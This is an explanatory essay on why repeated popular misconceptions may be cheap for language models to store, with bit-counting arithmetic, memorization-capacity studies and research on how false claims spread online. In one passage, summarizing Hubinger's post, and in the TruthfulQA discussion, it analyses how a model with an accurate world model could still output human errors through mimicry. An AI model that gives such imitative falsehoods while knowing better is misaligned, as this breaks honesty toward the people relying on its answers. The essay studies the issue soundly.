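# Why repeated popular misconceptions are cheap for language models to store

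## The compression argument and the objection from repeated falsehoods

Developers train language models on a very large body of human writing, which is full of errors such as wrong dates, bad arithmetic and popular misconceptions. The compression argument gives a reason to expect a fairly truthful model all the same. On this view, an accurate model of the world describes human writing more briefly than a catalog of human mistakes does, and training favours the shorter description. The repetition objection is that popular misconceptions, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, are few, and people repeat them in nearly the same words. A catalog of them would therefore be short, and a model could store it alongside an accurate picture of the world using little extra capacity.

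### Prediction as compression

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually follows more probable. The penalty at each position, called the log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 1/2 after "The capital of France is", the loss on "Paris" is 1 bit. At a probability of 1/1,024, it would be 10 bits. The loss for a whole passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

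The connection with compression goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. His 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes a person guessing a passage letter by letter while an assistant writes a dash for each correct guess and the right letter for each wrong one. A second person who guesses in exactly the same way could rebuild the whole passage from this record, since their own guess is correct wherever there is a dash. A better guesser leaves less information to send. Shannon measured what remains as entropy, the average number of bits needed to predict the next item. Someone who knows only that English uses 26 letters and a space needs 4.76 bits per character. Knowing how often each letter occurs lowers this to 4.03, and knowing how often each pair of letters occurs lowers it to 3.32.

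Arithmetic coding does by machine what the twin does. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to the model's probabilities, giving "A" the stretch from 0 to 0.45. It then divides that stretch the same way among the possible second letters, and "I" gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the coder sends a short binary number that identifies the final interval. The width of that interval is the probability of the whole string, so a more probable string has a wider interval, which takes fewer digits to identify.

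The number of bits sent is the text's code length. It exceeds the model's total log loss by at most 2 bits for the entire text, according to Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. Delétang and colleagues conclude that ordinary language-model training is training for maximum compression. The same equivalence appears in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), where it means in practice that a model with lower loss on a text can store that text losslessly in fewer bits.

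The slogan that language modeling is compression needs qualifying, because a good predictor is easy to turn into a good compressor but the reverse may not be possible. Mazor and colleagues prove that an efficient compressor yields an equally good predictor if it is monotone, meaning that it preserves the alphabetical order of its inputs, as arithmetic coding does. Without that condition, the conversion can fail if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography rests). In that case, some efficient compressor can shrink text from certain sources to the theoretical minimum, while every efficient predictor falls short by an amount that grows with the length of the text. These sources are cryptographic constructions, and ordinary prose may contain nothing like them. The theorem still matters when reasoning from short descriptions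 to trained models, because a text can have a short description that a next-token predictor cannot use.

### Description length

A code length covers only the text, but a receiver also needs the model to decode the text. Description length is therefore the number of bits that specify the model, L(M), plus the code length of the data given the model, L(D|M). The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that minimizes L(M) + L(D|M).

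Suppose we have 10,000 multiplication problems with answers between 0 and 1,023, and we count only the answers. Suppose also that a multiplication program takes 500 bits to write down.

- With the rule: 500 bits for the model + 0 bits for the answers = 500 bits.
- Without it: 0 bits for the model + 10,000 × 10 bits for the answers = 100,000 bits.

Now suppose one answer in a hundred is wrong, and the errors are scattered, meaning they follow no pattern. Each wrong answer adds nearly 17 bits to the first account. Between 6 and 7 of those bits are needed because the model gave an error only a 1% chance at that point, and another 10 because nothing indicates which wrong number will appear. If all the wrong answers came from one faulty rule, such as forgetting to carry, they would be systematic errors. A second short program would then produce them, and the 10 bits would no longer be needed.

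The first term is awkward in practice because the training loss contains only the second, L(D|M), and a developer fixes the number of weights in advance. When Delétang and colleagues do include the model's size, they count two bytes per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights adds 14 gigabytes to the total. They also mention prequential coding, in which the sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and train it in step as the text is sent, so the weights don't have to be sent. The extra bits needed to learn something then appear as high loss on the first few passages that contain it.

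### The premises of the compression argument

Different writers have made different parts of the argument. Its first premise is that a great many true statements reflect the same world. A small stroke can take away a person's speech, scans show activity throughout the brain, and the brain consumes about a fifth of the body's energy. All of this fits a brain that is in use everywhere, so a model that represents that fact predicts a little better in thousands of passages on different subjects. Representing the claim that people use only 10% of their brains doesn't help it predict any of those passages. The best-known version of the premise comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, who said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand the reality that led people to write it. Sutskever was disputing the view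 that prediction can at best match human performance, so his point was about ability more than truthfulness, but it makes the same inference from text to the world behind it.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues assume that factual statements tend to appear near other factual statements, and false ones near false ones. If so, a model that can tell the two kinds of passage apart will predict their later tokens more accurately. Training would therefore favor learning to distinguish true from false, but not preferring the truth, since the same skill would also make the model better at continuing a false passage with more falsehoods.

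The second premise is that there are many ways to be wrong. A writer can misdate a battle to any of hundreds of years, so one person's mistake about it doesn't help predict the next person's, let alone a mistake about the brain. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, explains the contrast using description length. Suppose a body of text answers every problem twice, once correctly and once falsely. If the false answers are random, the learner has to memorize one per problem, and the false half of the text takes far longer to describe than the true half. If the false answers follow a single consistent rule, the two halves have descriptions of about the same length, and a preference for brevity alone would not favor either. Krestnikov uses this argument to motivate a set of training experiments and does not claim to have measured compression itself.

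The third premise is that models have limited capacity. A large enough model could store all its training text, including the falsehoods, and reach a perfect loss. According to a forum post called *The Slogan Strikes Again*, today's models are too small for that and must learn something instead. When capacity is limited, a fact that helps predict text in thousands of places should displace a thousand errors that each help only once.

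The idealized version of this premise comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work, which Delétang and colleagues summarize. Solomonoff's predictor mixes every predictor that a computer program can express, giving a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. On any text, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of an ℓ-bit program by at most ℓ bits. This limit stays the same however long the text is, so if some short program predicts human writing well, the mixture will soon do nearly as well. Nobody can run this predictor, and a neural network resembles it only roughly at best. Krestnikov writes that "models compress text, not reality", and the same is true of Solomonoff's predictor. It would approach the program that best predicts what people write, whether or not what they write is true.

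The compression argument is strongest when its defenders concede that people write false things and that a good predictor has to account for them. Often the most compact way to predict a mistake is to represent both the truth and how people get it wrong, just as a teacher who understands subtraction can predict a pupil's wrong answer better than one who has only collected wrong answers. On this reading, the model represents the world once, accurately, and treats errors as departures from that representation. How the model answers questions is a separate matter.

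Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, considers a system with an accurate world model whose training answers all came from people in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post on work with Paul Christiano. Two procedures fit those answers equally well. The honest one translates the question into the system's internal terms, works out the answer, and translates it back. The mimicking one looks up what a person would answer and outputs that. Mimicry seems simpler because it can treat the question as a string of characters, while the honest procedure needs a full mapping between internal terms and ordinary language. Hubinger thinks it quite plausible that this difference vanishes, because a world model that includes people must already contain most of that mapping. But he adds that if the people in the model reason with built-in mistakes, the simplest way to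 extract the mapping also copies the mistakes. A preference for simplicity can therefore lead a system to output human errors even when its world model is accurate.

### The repetition objection

The repetition objection seems to have no canonical statement, but its parts come from research on truthfulness, memorization and how claims spread between people. It applies only to the second premise of the compression argument. Slips do scatter, but the 10% claim isn't a slip, because thousands of people have written it and given the same number. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction for a panel of independent AI systems that judges whether statements are true. They expect the members' idiosyncratic biases to cancel out and the errors common to all of them to remain.

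Krestnikov's consistent false rule compresses well because a short program generates many false answers. A popular misconception such as the 10% claim generates almost nothing beyond itself, but a model that stores it once can use it at every repetition. Storing it shortens the total description only if this saves more bits than the claim takes to store. The training text contains both the claim and the truth about brains, so the shortest description of that text may well contain both too.

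For this to make trouble for truthfulness, four claims have to hold.

1. Popular errors are few. Much of the false text that a model sees must consist of the same claims over and over, and not of mistakes that occur once each. A long tail of local and half-shared errors would bring back the expensive catalog on which the compression argument relies.
2. Their wording is stable. "We only use 10% of our brains" allows some variation, but after the first few words there are not many likely ways to go on, which is to say that the entropy of the remainder is low. If people phrased the claim afresh each time, a model could still learn it, but it would have to do so from the meaning, as it learns a fact.
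3. Models memorize repeated text readily. Low cost only makes storage affordable. Training must in fact lead the model to hold the particular claim or string, and near-duplicates, passages that repeat another with a few words changed, must count toward the repetition.
4. Stored errors affect answers. A model might hold the sentence about brains purely as something that people say, and answer correctly when a user asks.

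Claims 1 and 2 are about human writing and determine whether a misconception takes little capacity to store, while claim 3 determines whether a model stores it. Even if those three are right, the objection could still fail on claim 4, because the most useful thing to store about a misconception may be the true fact that many people believe it.

An error that gets through all four steps is an imitative falsehood, a term from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which introduced a well-known test of truthfulness. It means a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. A wrong product in a multiplication, by contrast, normally shows that the model has not learned its training text well enough, and better training should remove it. Because the training objective rewards imitative falsehoods, Lin and colleagues expected larger models, which fit their training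 text more closely, to produce more of them and fewer errors like the wrong product. Evans and colleagues apply the same reasoning to text prediction in general and conclude that it is unlikely to produce truthful systems without modification, though they call the argument speculative.

Model size also affects the capacity premise. If a model gives true answers because it has no room to store the errors, then each increase in capacity weakens that reason, starting with the errors that take up the least space. A defender of the compression argument can answer that a larger model also represents the world better, and so contains more information that contradicts the 10% claim. But this doesn't settle whether the model will output the truth or the misconception when asked a question that people usually get wrong.

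## What it costs in bits to store a repeated falsehood

A model that stores the 10% claim uses some capacity once and saves bits at every repetition, so storing the claim saves bits overall only when it comes up often enough.

### The break-even rule

Let n be the number of times a claim occurs in the training text, s the average number of bits saved at each occurrence, and c the storage cost. Storing the claim shortens the total description when

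n × s > c.

Storing the claim reduces the log loss each time it occurs. If the claim's words have probability q₀ under the model without the stored claim and q₁ with it, the saving is s = log₂(q₁/q₀) bits. Suppose a model predicts that a sentence will give the percentage of their brains people use, and assigns equal probability to each whole percentage from 1 to 100. Encoding the number then takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Once the model has stored the claim, encoding the number takes almost no bits. If storing the claim takes 50 bits, the total saving exceeds this at the eighth occurrence.

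Such a claim can be "cheap" in three senses. It takes few bits to predict if it has few wordings, because once the model has predicted the claim, little uncertainty remains about the phrasing. It takes few bits to store if it adds little to what the model already represents. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an organization's founding year. An arbitrary 32-bit number takes 32 bits, but a year between 1500 and 2025 takes only about 9. Prior knowledge of this kind also reduces the benefit of storing a claim, since the model can already partly predict it. Finally, a claim that recurs takes few bits per occurrence, because the bits used to store it are spread over many uses. Fifty bits over 800 occurrences is a sixteenth of a bit each.

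Repetition by itself lowers only the average number of bits per occurrence. The 800th copy of a sentence doesn't reduce the total number of bits needed to store it or make the claim any easier to derive from other knowledge.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a question occurs 1,000 times in the training text. Writers answer it with a popular falsehood 800 times and with the truth 200 times.

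- A predictor that gives the truth 99% and the falsehood 1%: 800 × log₂(1/0.01) + 200 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 5,318 bits.
- A predictor that gives the falsehood 80% and the truth 20%: 800 × log₂(1/0.8) + 200 × log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 722 bits.

The second predictor, frequency matching, gives each completion a probability equal to its share of the text. It saves about 4,600 bits, roughly 92 times the 50 bits needed to store the falsehood.

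A two-part code gives almost the same total. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) describes a sequence of zeros and ones by first giving the number of each and then identifying the sequence among all those with the same counts. For 800 false and 200 true answers, the counts take about 10 bits and the order about 717. Nearly all of the bits therefore describe the order, which a predictor with no other clue cannot explain.

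Much of the 4,600-bit saving arises because the first predictor assigns nearly all its probability to an answer that most writers don't give. A predictor that gave each answer 50% would use 1,000 bits, so moving from there to frequency matching saves only 278. That is still more than the 50 bits storage takes, but if the question occurred 100 times instead of 1,000, the saving would be about 28 bits and storage would take more bits than it saved. Storing a misconception therefore saves the most when the model would otherwise assign a high probability to the truth.

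The example also shows that a preference for brevity can favor the truth only to a limited extent. Suppose the truth follows from the rest of the world model without any extra bits, while the falsehood takes 50. Solomonoff's scheme weights programs by their length, so the program with the falsehood starts with its weight reduced by a factor of 2⁵⁰. This penalty applies only once, but the program gains from better prediction each time the falsehood is repeated, so the 1,000 answers raise its relative weight by a factor of about 2⁴⁶⁰⁰.

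### Scattered, systematic and repeated errors

If the single falsehood were replaced with 800 different mistakes that occurred once each, and each took 20 bits to encode when the model didn't predict it, storing them all would take 16,000 bits and save 16,000. In practice, storing them would take slightly more bits than it saved, because the model would also have to store the context in which each mistake appears.

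The table compares these scattered errors with 800 wrong answers from one faulty rule and with one false claim that people write 800 times. The rule's size of 500 bits is an assumption, and the table leaves out the bits needed to tell when a writer is about to make an error.

| Kind of error | Bits to store | Bits saved | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered: 800 different mistakes | 16,000 | 16,000 | 0 |
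| Systematic: 800 wrong answers from one rule | 500 | 16,000 | 15,500 |
| Repeated: one false claim, 800 times | 50 | 16,000 | 15,950 |

The compression argument applies to scattered errors because they have no pattern that a model can reuse. Krestnikov's reasoning implies that the argument rules out systematic errors only if the false rule takes more bits than the true one, and experiments are needed to show whether trained models tend to learn the shorter description. The argument also doesn't rule out repeated errors. Storing a repeated error saves bits only if people keep repeating it, whereas a false rule also predicts wrong answers to problems that nobody has written down yet.

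### The cost of paraphrase

If people can word a claim in V equally likely ways, even a model that expects the claim needs another log₂ V bits per occurrence to identify the wording. Sixteen wordings add 4 bits each time, or 4,000 bits over the 1,000 answers in the example. Fewer bits are needed if writers favor some wordings over others. For example, if half of them use one sentence and the rest are spread evenly over the other fifteen, the wording adds about 3 bits per occurrence.

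Varied wording takes extra bits to encode, and the number is the same for true and false claims. Adding 4,000 bits to both predictors brings their totals to about 9,318 and 4,722. The difference is still about 4,600, so the misconception is just as worth storing as before.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same separation in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, using a mathematical model of text in which each sentence combines a piece of knowledge with a syntactic pattern that expresses it. Facts that recur belong in the model part of the description length. The choice among rephrasings of one fact is random, so an efficient coder leaves it in the other part, the code length of the text.

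This assumes that the model stores the claim separately from its wording. If it stored whole strings instead, sixteen wordings would need sixteen entries, and each would be used only 50 times on average across 800 occurrences. Stable wording therefore matters most for a model that memorizes strings. Measured rates of memorization indicate how far real models do this.

### How many bits fit in a parameter

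To compare these storage requirements with a model's size, we need to know how many bits each parameter (weight) can hold. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves a general limit by counting. A model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. If there are K questions, each with A possible answers, there are A^K ways to assign answers to questions. A model family that can store any of these assignments must therefore satisfy bW ≥ K log₂ A. The proof doesn't depend on whether the answers are true.

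Trained models store far fewer bits of information than their weights take up. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models store by training them on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, so a model could not infer them from anything else. Together with the person's pronoun, these details contain 47.6 bits, so the 50 bits in the worked example are about the size of a short biography. They then calculated how many bits a model must hold to predict the names and details as well as it did, and divided by the number of parameters.

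After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters reached a peak of at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. The facts are all about fictional people, so the figure readily applies to false claims too.

In the same experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li varied how much the biographies were paraphrased. In the main dataset, each kind of detail had 50 sentence templates, so a person's biography rarely appeared twice in the same form. In a second version, each person had one fixed biography, and in a third, a language model wrote 40 biographies of each person. Capacity was near 2 bits per parameter in all three. It was slightly lower with fixed wording, which they attribute to models using some capacity for sentence structure.

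They also tested what happens when most of the text contains other facts. When seven-eighths of the training tokens described 100 million other people, most of whom the model never saw twice, its capacity for the useful biographies fell by a factor of 20 if it saw each of those biographies 100 times. With 1,000 exposures, capacity fell only by a factor of 1.3, so the one-off facts largely affected the speed of learning, even though the models learned almost none of them. When the same share of tokens described only 1,000 people over and over, capacity for the useful biographies didn't change. This is close to the contrast between scattered and repeated errors.

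Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used a different method and estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. To measure how many bits a model had memorized, they subtracted the data's code length under the trained model from its true information content. As the datasets grew, this number rose and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. Storing the weights at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. They regard their figures as lower bounds because training may not find the best possible weights.

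Morris and colleagues found that when a dataset of real text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized fewer details of individual passages and relied more on patterns that many passages share. This supports the compression argument's premise about capacity, but limited capacity is less likely to remove popular errors, because a misconception that appears in thousands of passages is itself a shared pattern.

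Work from 2026 mostly supports a figure near 2:

- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest model that could recall every one of a set of random facts, allowing up to 40,000 exposures. On their six largest datasets, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. They also report that the parameters outside the table of token vectors grow much more slowly than the number of facts. But in their largest experiment that table contained 99% of all parameters, so this finding doesn't imply a much higher total capacity.
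- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. This too is a lower bound, since the largest dataset gave the highest reading.
- Li tested recall of facts, many of them obscure, in 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size. In a similar set of models with known release dates, newer ones did not recall significantly more for their size. Li measured correct answers and not bits, but the result gives some reason to apply the earlier capacity figures to recent models.

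If each misconception takes 200 bits, about as much as four invented biographies, then 10,000 of them take 2 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 1 million parameters, or about 0.014% of a model with 7 billion parameters. The share is about 0.008% at 3.6 bits per parameter, and about 0.029% at the 1 bit per parameter measured for less frequent facts.

Measurements on real facts give a similar answer. Lu, Li and colleagues estimate in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters to memorize Wikidata's 15 billion facts after 100 passes through them. That is about 67 parameters per fact, or 670,000 for 10,000 misconceptions of similar size. The number of misconceptions is the weakest assumption, but even 700,000 of them, at 200 bits each, would fill only 1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's capacity.

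### Competition for limited capacity

A claim can pass the break-even test and still not be worth storing if another use of the same capacity would save more. Let λ be the number of bits of code length that one bit of capacity would save in its best alternative use. The rule then becomes n × s > λ × c. In the worked example, each stored bit saves about 92 bits, so the misconception is worth storing only if λ is below about 92.

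Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare this to packing a knapsack, where the best items are those with the most value for the space they take up. They trained models of different sizes on a mix of invented biographies and ordinary web text. In one run, biographies made up a fifth of the training text, and a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even though each appeared about 3,000 times. If their account is right, λ in that run was above 3,000, and a model of that size trained on that text would not store a misconception that occurs 800 times.

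Under their theory, a claim's length also matters less than the repetition objection suggests. A claim that can't be derived from anything else takes as many bits to store as it saves at each occurrence. Since c equals s, the rule reduces to n > λ, which doesn't depend on length. A short misconception takes up less space, but a long one that occurs equally often saves just as much per bit stored.

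Larger models can learn rarer facts. Gu and colleagues found that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact was proportional to model size raised to the power −1.15, against a predicted −1.28. By the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about fourteen times rarer. They saw a similar pattern in existing models from three families, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears online. As capacity increases, popular misconceptions are among the first errors frequent enough for a model to learn, while scattered errors remain too rare.

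Models also learn claims more easily when the same amount of text covers fewer of them. One model learned none of the biographies of 1.28 million people when they made up too small a share of its training text. Discarding half of the people raised accuracy to about 37%, because each remaining person appeared twice as often. Adding compact versions of real biographies, with just a name, birth date and occupation, also raised the number of facts learned, by a factor of 20 in one setting. A slogan has the same advantage over a long explanation, because the claim can appear more often in the same number of tokens.

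### Why a cheap list does not replace a world model

This arithmetic is compatible with the compression argument, because a short list of popular errors adds to a world model rather than replacing it. If a model gave up its knowledge of brains to make room for the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, it would save bits on passages that repeat the claim but need slightly more bits for every other passage about the brain.

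Li divides a model's parameters into one share for specific facts, another for skills such as reasoning, and a third for language itself. Better training can make skills more compact, but a fact that nothing else implies still needs its own bits, and so does an arbitrary false claim. On this division, misconceptions take up part of the share for specific facts. At around 0.014% of the model, they hardly reduce the space left for anything else.

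Storing both answers, along with which kind of source tends to give each, can also bring the code length below that of frequency matching. Suppose all 800 false completions in the example came from self-help pages and all 200 true ones from textbooks. A model that recognized the kind of page could predict nearly every answer, which would eliminate most of the remaining 722 bits.

The reply is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the compression argument first seemed to. Pressure toward short descriptions can still favor an accurate picture of the world, though it is no reason to expect that the model won't store popular falsehoods.

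### Training is not an ideal coder

The break-even rule describes a coder that stores whatever shortens the total description. But models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss and is not guaranteed to find the shortest description. An ideal coder could store a 50-bit claim in full the first time it appeared. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, models memorized almost no facts accurately in fewer than about 35 passes through the data, and their capacity kept growing until about 1,000 passes. Facts learned later also overwrote earlier ones.

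Training by gradient descent can also fail to compress redundant facts that an ideal compressor would. Lu and colleagues trained small models on a table of real companies, asking for a company's legal representative in some examples and for the company given its representative in others. The two directions contain the same information, yet the models did no better than when the two sets of facts concerned different companies. They also saved no capacity when learning companies' longitudes along with the differences between those longitudes. They saved capacity only when two related facts about a company had the same form, such as its type and the code for that type.

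This inefficiency affects truths as well as misconceptions. The compression argument assumes that a truth takes few extra bits to store because it follows from the rest of the world model. If a model stores a derivable truth as an independent fact, the truth loses that advantage, and whether the model favors it over the misconception depends on how often each appears in the training data. The loss may not be permanent. Basareh and colleagues found that data with logical structure needed smaller models than random data, but only after they tuned the training process thoroughly. When they tuned just the learning rate and batch size, structured and random facts needed models of the same size.

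## How misconceptions are copied and why their wording settles

Storing a string saves bits only if people keep writing the same string. Someone who passes on a claim can paste it, retype it from memory or put it in their own words, and only pasting reliably reproduces the same tokens. The repetition objection depends on popular falsehoods being repeated nearly word for word.

### How faithfully people copy text

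Between April 2009 and October 2011, Facebook had no button for sharing a text post, so users who wanted to pass on a message had to copy a friend's status update and paste it into their own. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) used anonymized posts from this period to follow 4,087 messages, which users had posted more than 460 million times. They found the messages by searching for instructions such as "copy and paste" or "repost", and treated posts that shared enough four-word sequences as versions of one message. They then linked each post to the most similar earlier post by one of the user's friends. They counted a post as a copy if its wording exactly matched a friend's earlier post, and as a mutation if its wording was new.

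One message began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", added that no one should go broke because they get sick, and asked readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. Users copied this exact wording over 470,000 times. Another 60,000 copies had "thinks that" in front, so that the sentence followed the user's name. Of all copies of the message, 89% were exact and 11% introduced a change.

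If every copy in a chain has the same 11% chance of changing the wording, the original wording survives n copies with probability 0.89ⁿ. About 56% of chains would still have it after five copies, and 31% after ten.

A changed copy usually keeps most of the text. Averaged over many messages, a four-word sequence from the middle of the most popular version also appeared in 70.2% of the other versions. The figure was 59.3% for the first four words and 50.3% for the last four. Adamic and colleagues suggest that people sometimes miss the beginning or end when they select text, and that they type their additions before or after the pasted text.

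The mutation rate also gives a rough idea of how predictable copied text is. A predictor given the version a user was copying could assign an exact copy a probability of 89%. It would then need log₂(1/0.89), or about 0.17 bits, to encode all 35 words. A changed copy would need about 3.2 bits, plus the bits to describe the edit.

The health care message is a political appeal, not a misconception, so its mutation rate may not apply to false claims. Some users also changed its meaning, turning it into a joke about people who can't afford beer or an attack on the health care reform that the original seemed to support. The sample probably overstates how faithfully people copy in general, since nearly all the messages asked readers to copy them. Adamic and colleagues also point out that linking each post to the most similar earlier one makes the estimate of change conservative.

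### Why a few versions dominate

One wording can become dominant without being better than the others. Adamic and colleagues explain this pattern with a Yule process, a model that biologists first used for the number of species in a genus. Every post has the same chance of producing another post, so a version with 1,000 posts gains new ones ten times as fast as a version with 100, and an early lead tends to grow.

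When mutations are very rare, the model predicts that a fraction 1/(y(y + 1)) of versions will have exactly y posts, so half appear once, a sixth appear twice, and a tiny number appear hundreds of thousands of times. The counts for 121 of the 123 largest messages fitted a power law with an exponent close to the predicted 2. A distribution like this has many rare wordings but fairly low entropy, because a few common ones account for a large share of the posts.

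Wording settles only in this limited sense. Users copying a popular version changed it as often as users copying an unpopular one, and mutation rates stayed constant over time, so users were not converging on one best wording. Messages with low mutation rates did not spread more widely than the rest.

These messages stay stable mainly because people copy and paste them, but form also affects which versions spread. Slightly shorter versions did a little better than longer ones, while very short versions, which may have lost part of the message, did worse. Versions with more spelling errors were slightly less popular. Some phrases helped a message spread whatever its subject. For example, versions that included a prediction that most readers "won't" copy the message but those with some admirable quality "will" averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 for versions overall.

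When people repeat a claim from memory instead of pasting it, a short claim with few details has an advantage. Qualifiers are easy to lose. For example, water boils at 100 °C at sea-level pressure, but people usually leave out the condition, which makes the sentence less accurate and easier to predict. Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026) found in *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* that simplification was one of the two main ways long-lived conspiracy claims changed. The other was assimilation, which in research on rumors means adjusting a story to fit what the teller already believes.

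Writers who rely on secondary sources can preserve an error in much the same way. If ten writers take an incorrect figure from one textbook without checking the original research, all ten of their articles will repeat the mistake, often in similar words. The articles look like independent reports, but together they provide no more evidence than one. An arbitrary detail that recurs in all of them suggests a common source, because independent writers would be unlikely to invent the same detail. For example, some versions of the Facebook health care message asked readers to keep it up for "the next 24 hours" instead of "the rest of the day", and later copies kept whichever phrase their source had used.

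Identical wording can also arise without copying. One Facebook game asked users to add their place of birth, and many versions came out the same because large numbers of people were born in the same big cities. Similarly, a shared intuition could lead many people independently to the same false belief and to similar words for it.

### A false number that survived every edit

*Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) followed a misconception about the calendar through copied Facebook status updates. The message said that a certain month had five Fridays, five Saturdays and five Sundays, that "this happens once every 823 years", and that passing it on would bring money.

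October 2010 did have five of each day, so the first part of the message was true when that version circulated. The October version spread again in January 2011, when it was out of date, and this seems to have prompted a new version about July 2011, which also had the right days. Another version correctly claimed five Saturdays, Sundays and Mondays for October 2011. By summer 2013, the text was circulating as a photo that again named July, though the correct month for 2013 was March. Users shared one such photo more than 1.2 million times.

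The figure of 823 years stayed the same throughout. It was never true, because on average one month a year has five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, and no month's arrangement of weekdays can take 823 years to recur when the Gregorian calendar repeats exactly every 400. A user could check the month on a calendar, but checking the interval took some calculation. Friggeri and colleagues suggest that users may not have corrected the month in 2013 because a photo is harder to edit than text.

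A model could treat this message as a template with one blank for the month, which users kept updating. A month can have five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays only if it has 31 days. Seven months do, so predicting the month takes at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. Predicting the false number after "once every" takes almost none.

Hundreds of users posted corrections, some listing the next months with the same pattern. The corrections didn't spread, and Friggeri and colleagues note that these posts promised no money and often didn't ask anyone to copy them. The difference was even larger for a hoax claiming that Facebook would start charging for accounts. Users posted versions of the hoax 12.7 million times, but messages debunking it reached only about 5,000 copies.

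The three most popular parodies of that hoax reached 8.6 million posts. One told users to avoid the fee by dancing the Macarena on the dining table. Parodies reuse the wording of a false claim without asserting it, so there can be many more similar strings than people who believed the claim.

Unlike most misconceptions, including the claim that people use 10% of their brains, the calendar message offered a reward for copying it. But both claims contain an arbitrary number that few readers can check, and the calendar message shows that such a number can survive while people rewrite the words around it.

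### Claims that last while their wording changes

Other evidence suggests that a false claim can persist without fixed wording, and that fixed wording may even be a disadvantage. Cheng and colleagues studied 446,829 English-language Twitter posts about COVID-19 conspiracy theories from January 2020 to November 2022. They represented each post's meaning as a vector and grouped posts with similar enough vectors into one claim. They then measured how far each claim's meaning drifted and how long people kept posting it. Claims that drifted more were 27% more likely to persist than claims that didn't change.

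Cheng and colleagues suggest that new versions hold people's attention and bring old claims back into circulation. The association may also arise because claims that survive longer have more time to change. Their method limits how much change they could see, because it would count a version that differed too much from all the others as a separate claim.

They describe a story that stayed the same overall while its details changed. Early versions claimed that COVID-19 came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, while later ones claimed it came from a laboratory in Winnipeg or the US military's Fort Detrick. Users changed the place, as they did the month in the calendar message. But the surrounding sentences varied much more, so a model would have to store the story rather than a particular string.

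*Lost in translation* (2023) compared fact-checks from around the world and found similar drift. Versions of a false claim became steadily less alike over time.

Even direct quotations change as people copy them. Stanford SNAP's *Visualizations and plots*, from a project that tracked phrases across online news and blogs, lists 61 variants of "lipstick on a pig". Writers cut the quotation at different points or changed some of its words. A popular misconception usually has no official text to quote, so its wording is even freer to vary.

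The second premise of the repetition objection, that popular errors have stable wording, therefore holds for only some falsehoods. Chain messages and slogans have nearly fixed wording. Conspiracy theories often keep the same core claim while the sentences change, so they are less suited to being stored as whole strings. The objection can still apply to them if a model stores the claim separately from its wording.

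### Whether false text is easier to predict

Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at ESADE Business School, analyzed more than 92,000 articles and found that misinformation was easier to read than reliable news and 15% less lexically diverse, meaning that it used a narrower range of words. The narrower vocabulary is only limited evidence that falsehoods take few bits to encode, because the categories of misinformation included clickbait and hate speech, which need not contain a false claim.

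The finding that misinformation is easier to read has not held up consistently. In *On the Readability of Misinformation in Comparison to the Truth*, Tavakoli, Alani and Burel put the difference in the 92,000-article study at 3%. They also applied six readability formulas to one set of news articles and three sets of short claims, each with equal numbers of true and false items. False items were harder to read in three of the four sets. In the news articles, false items averaged 29 words per sentence and true ones averaged 25.

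The exception was a set of 54,000 claims that people wrote for fact-checking research. Tavakoli and colleagues consider it unrepresentative of what people publish online. They also point out that the 92,000-article study used only one dataset.

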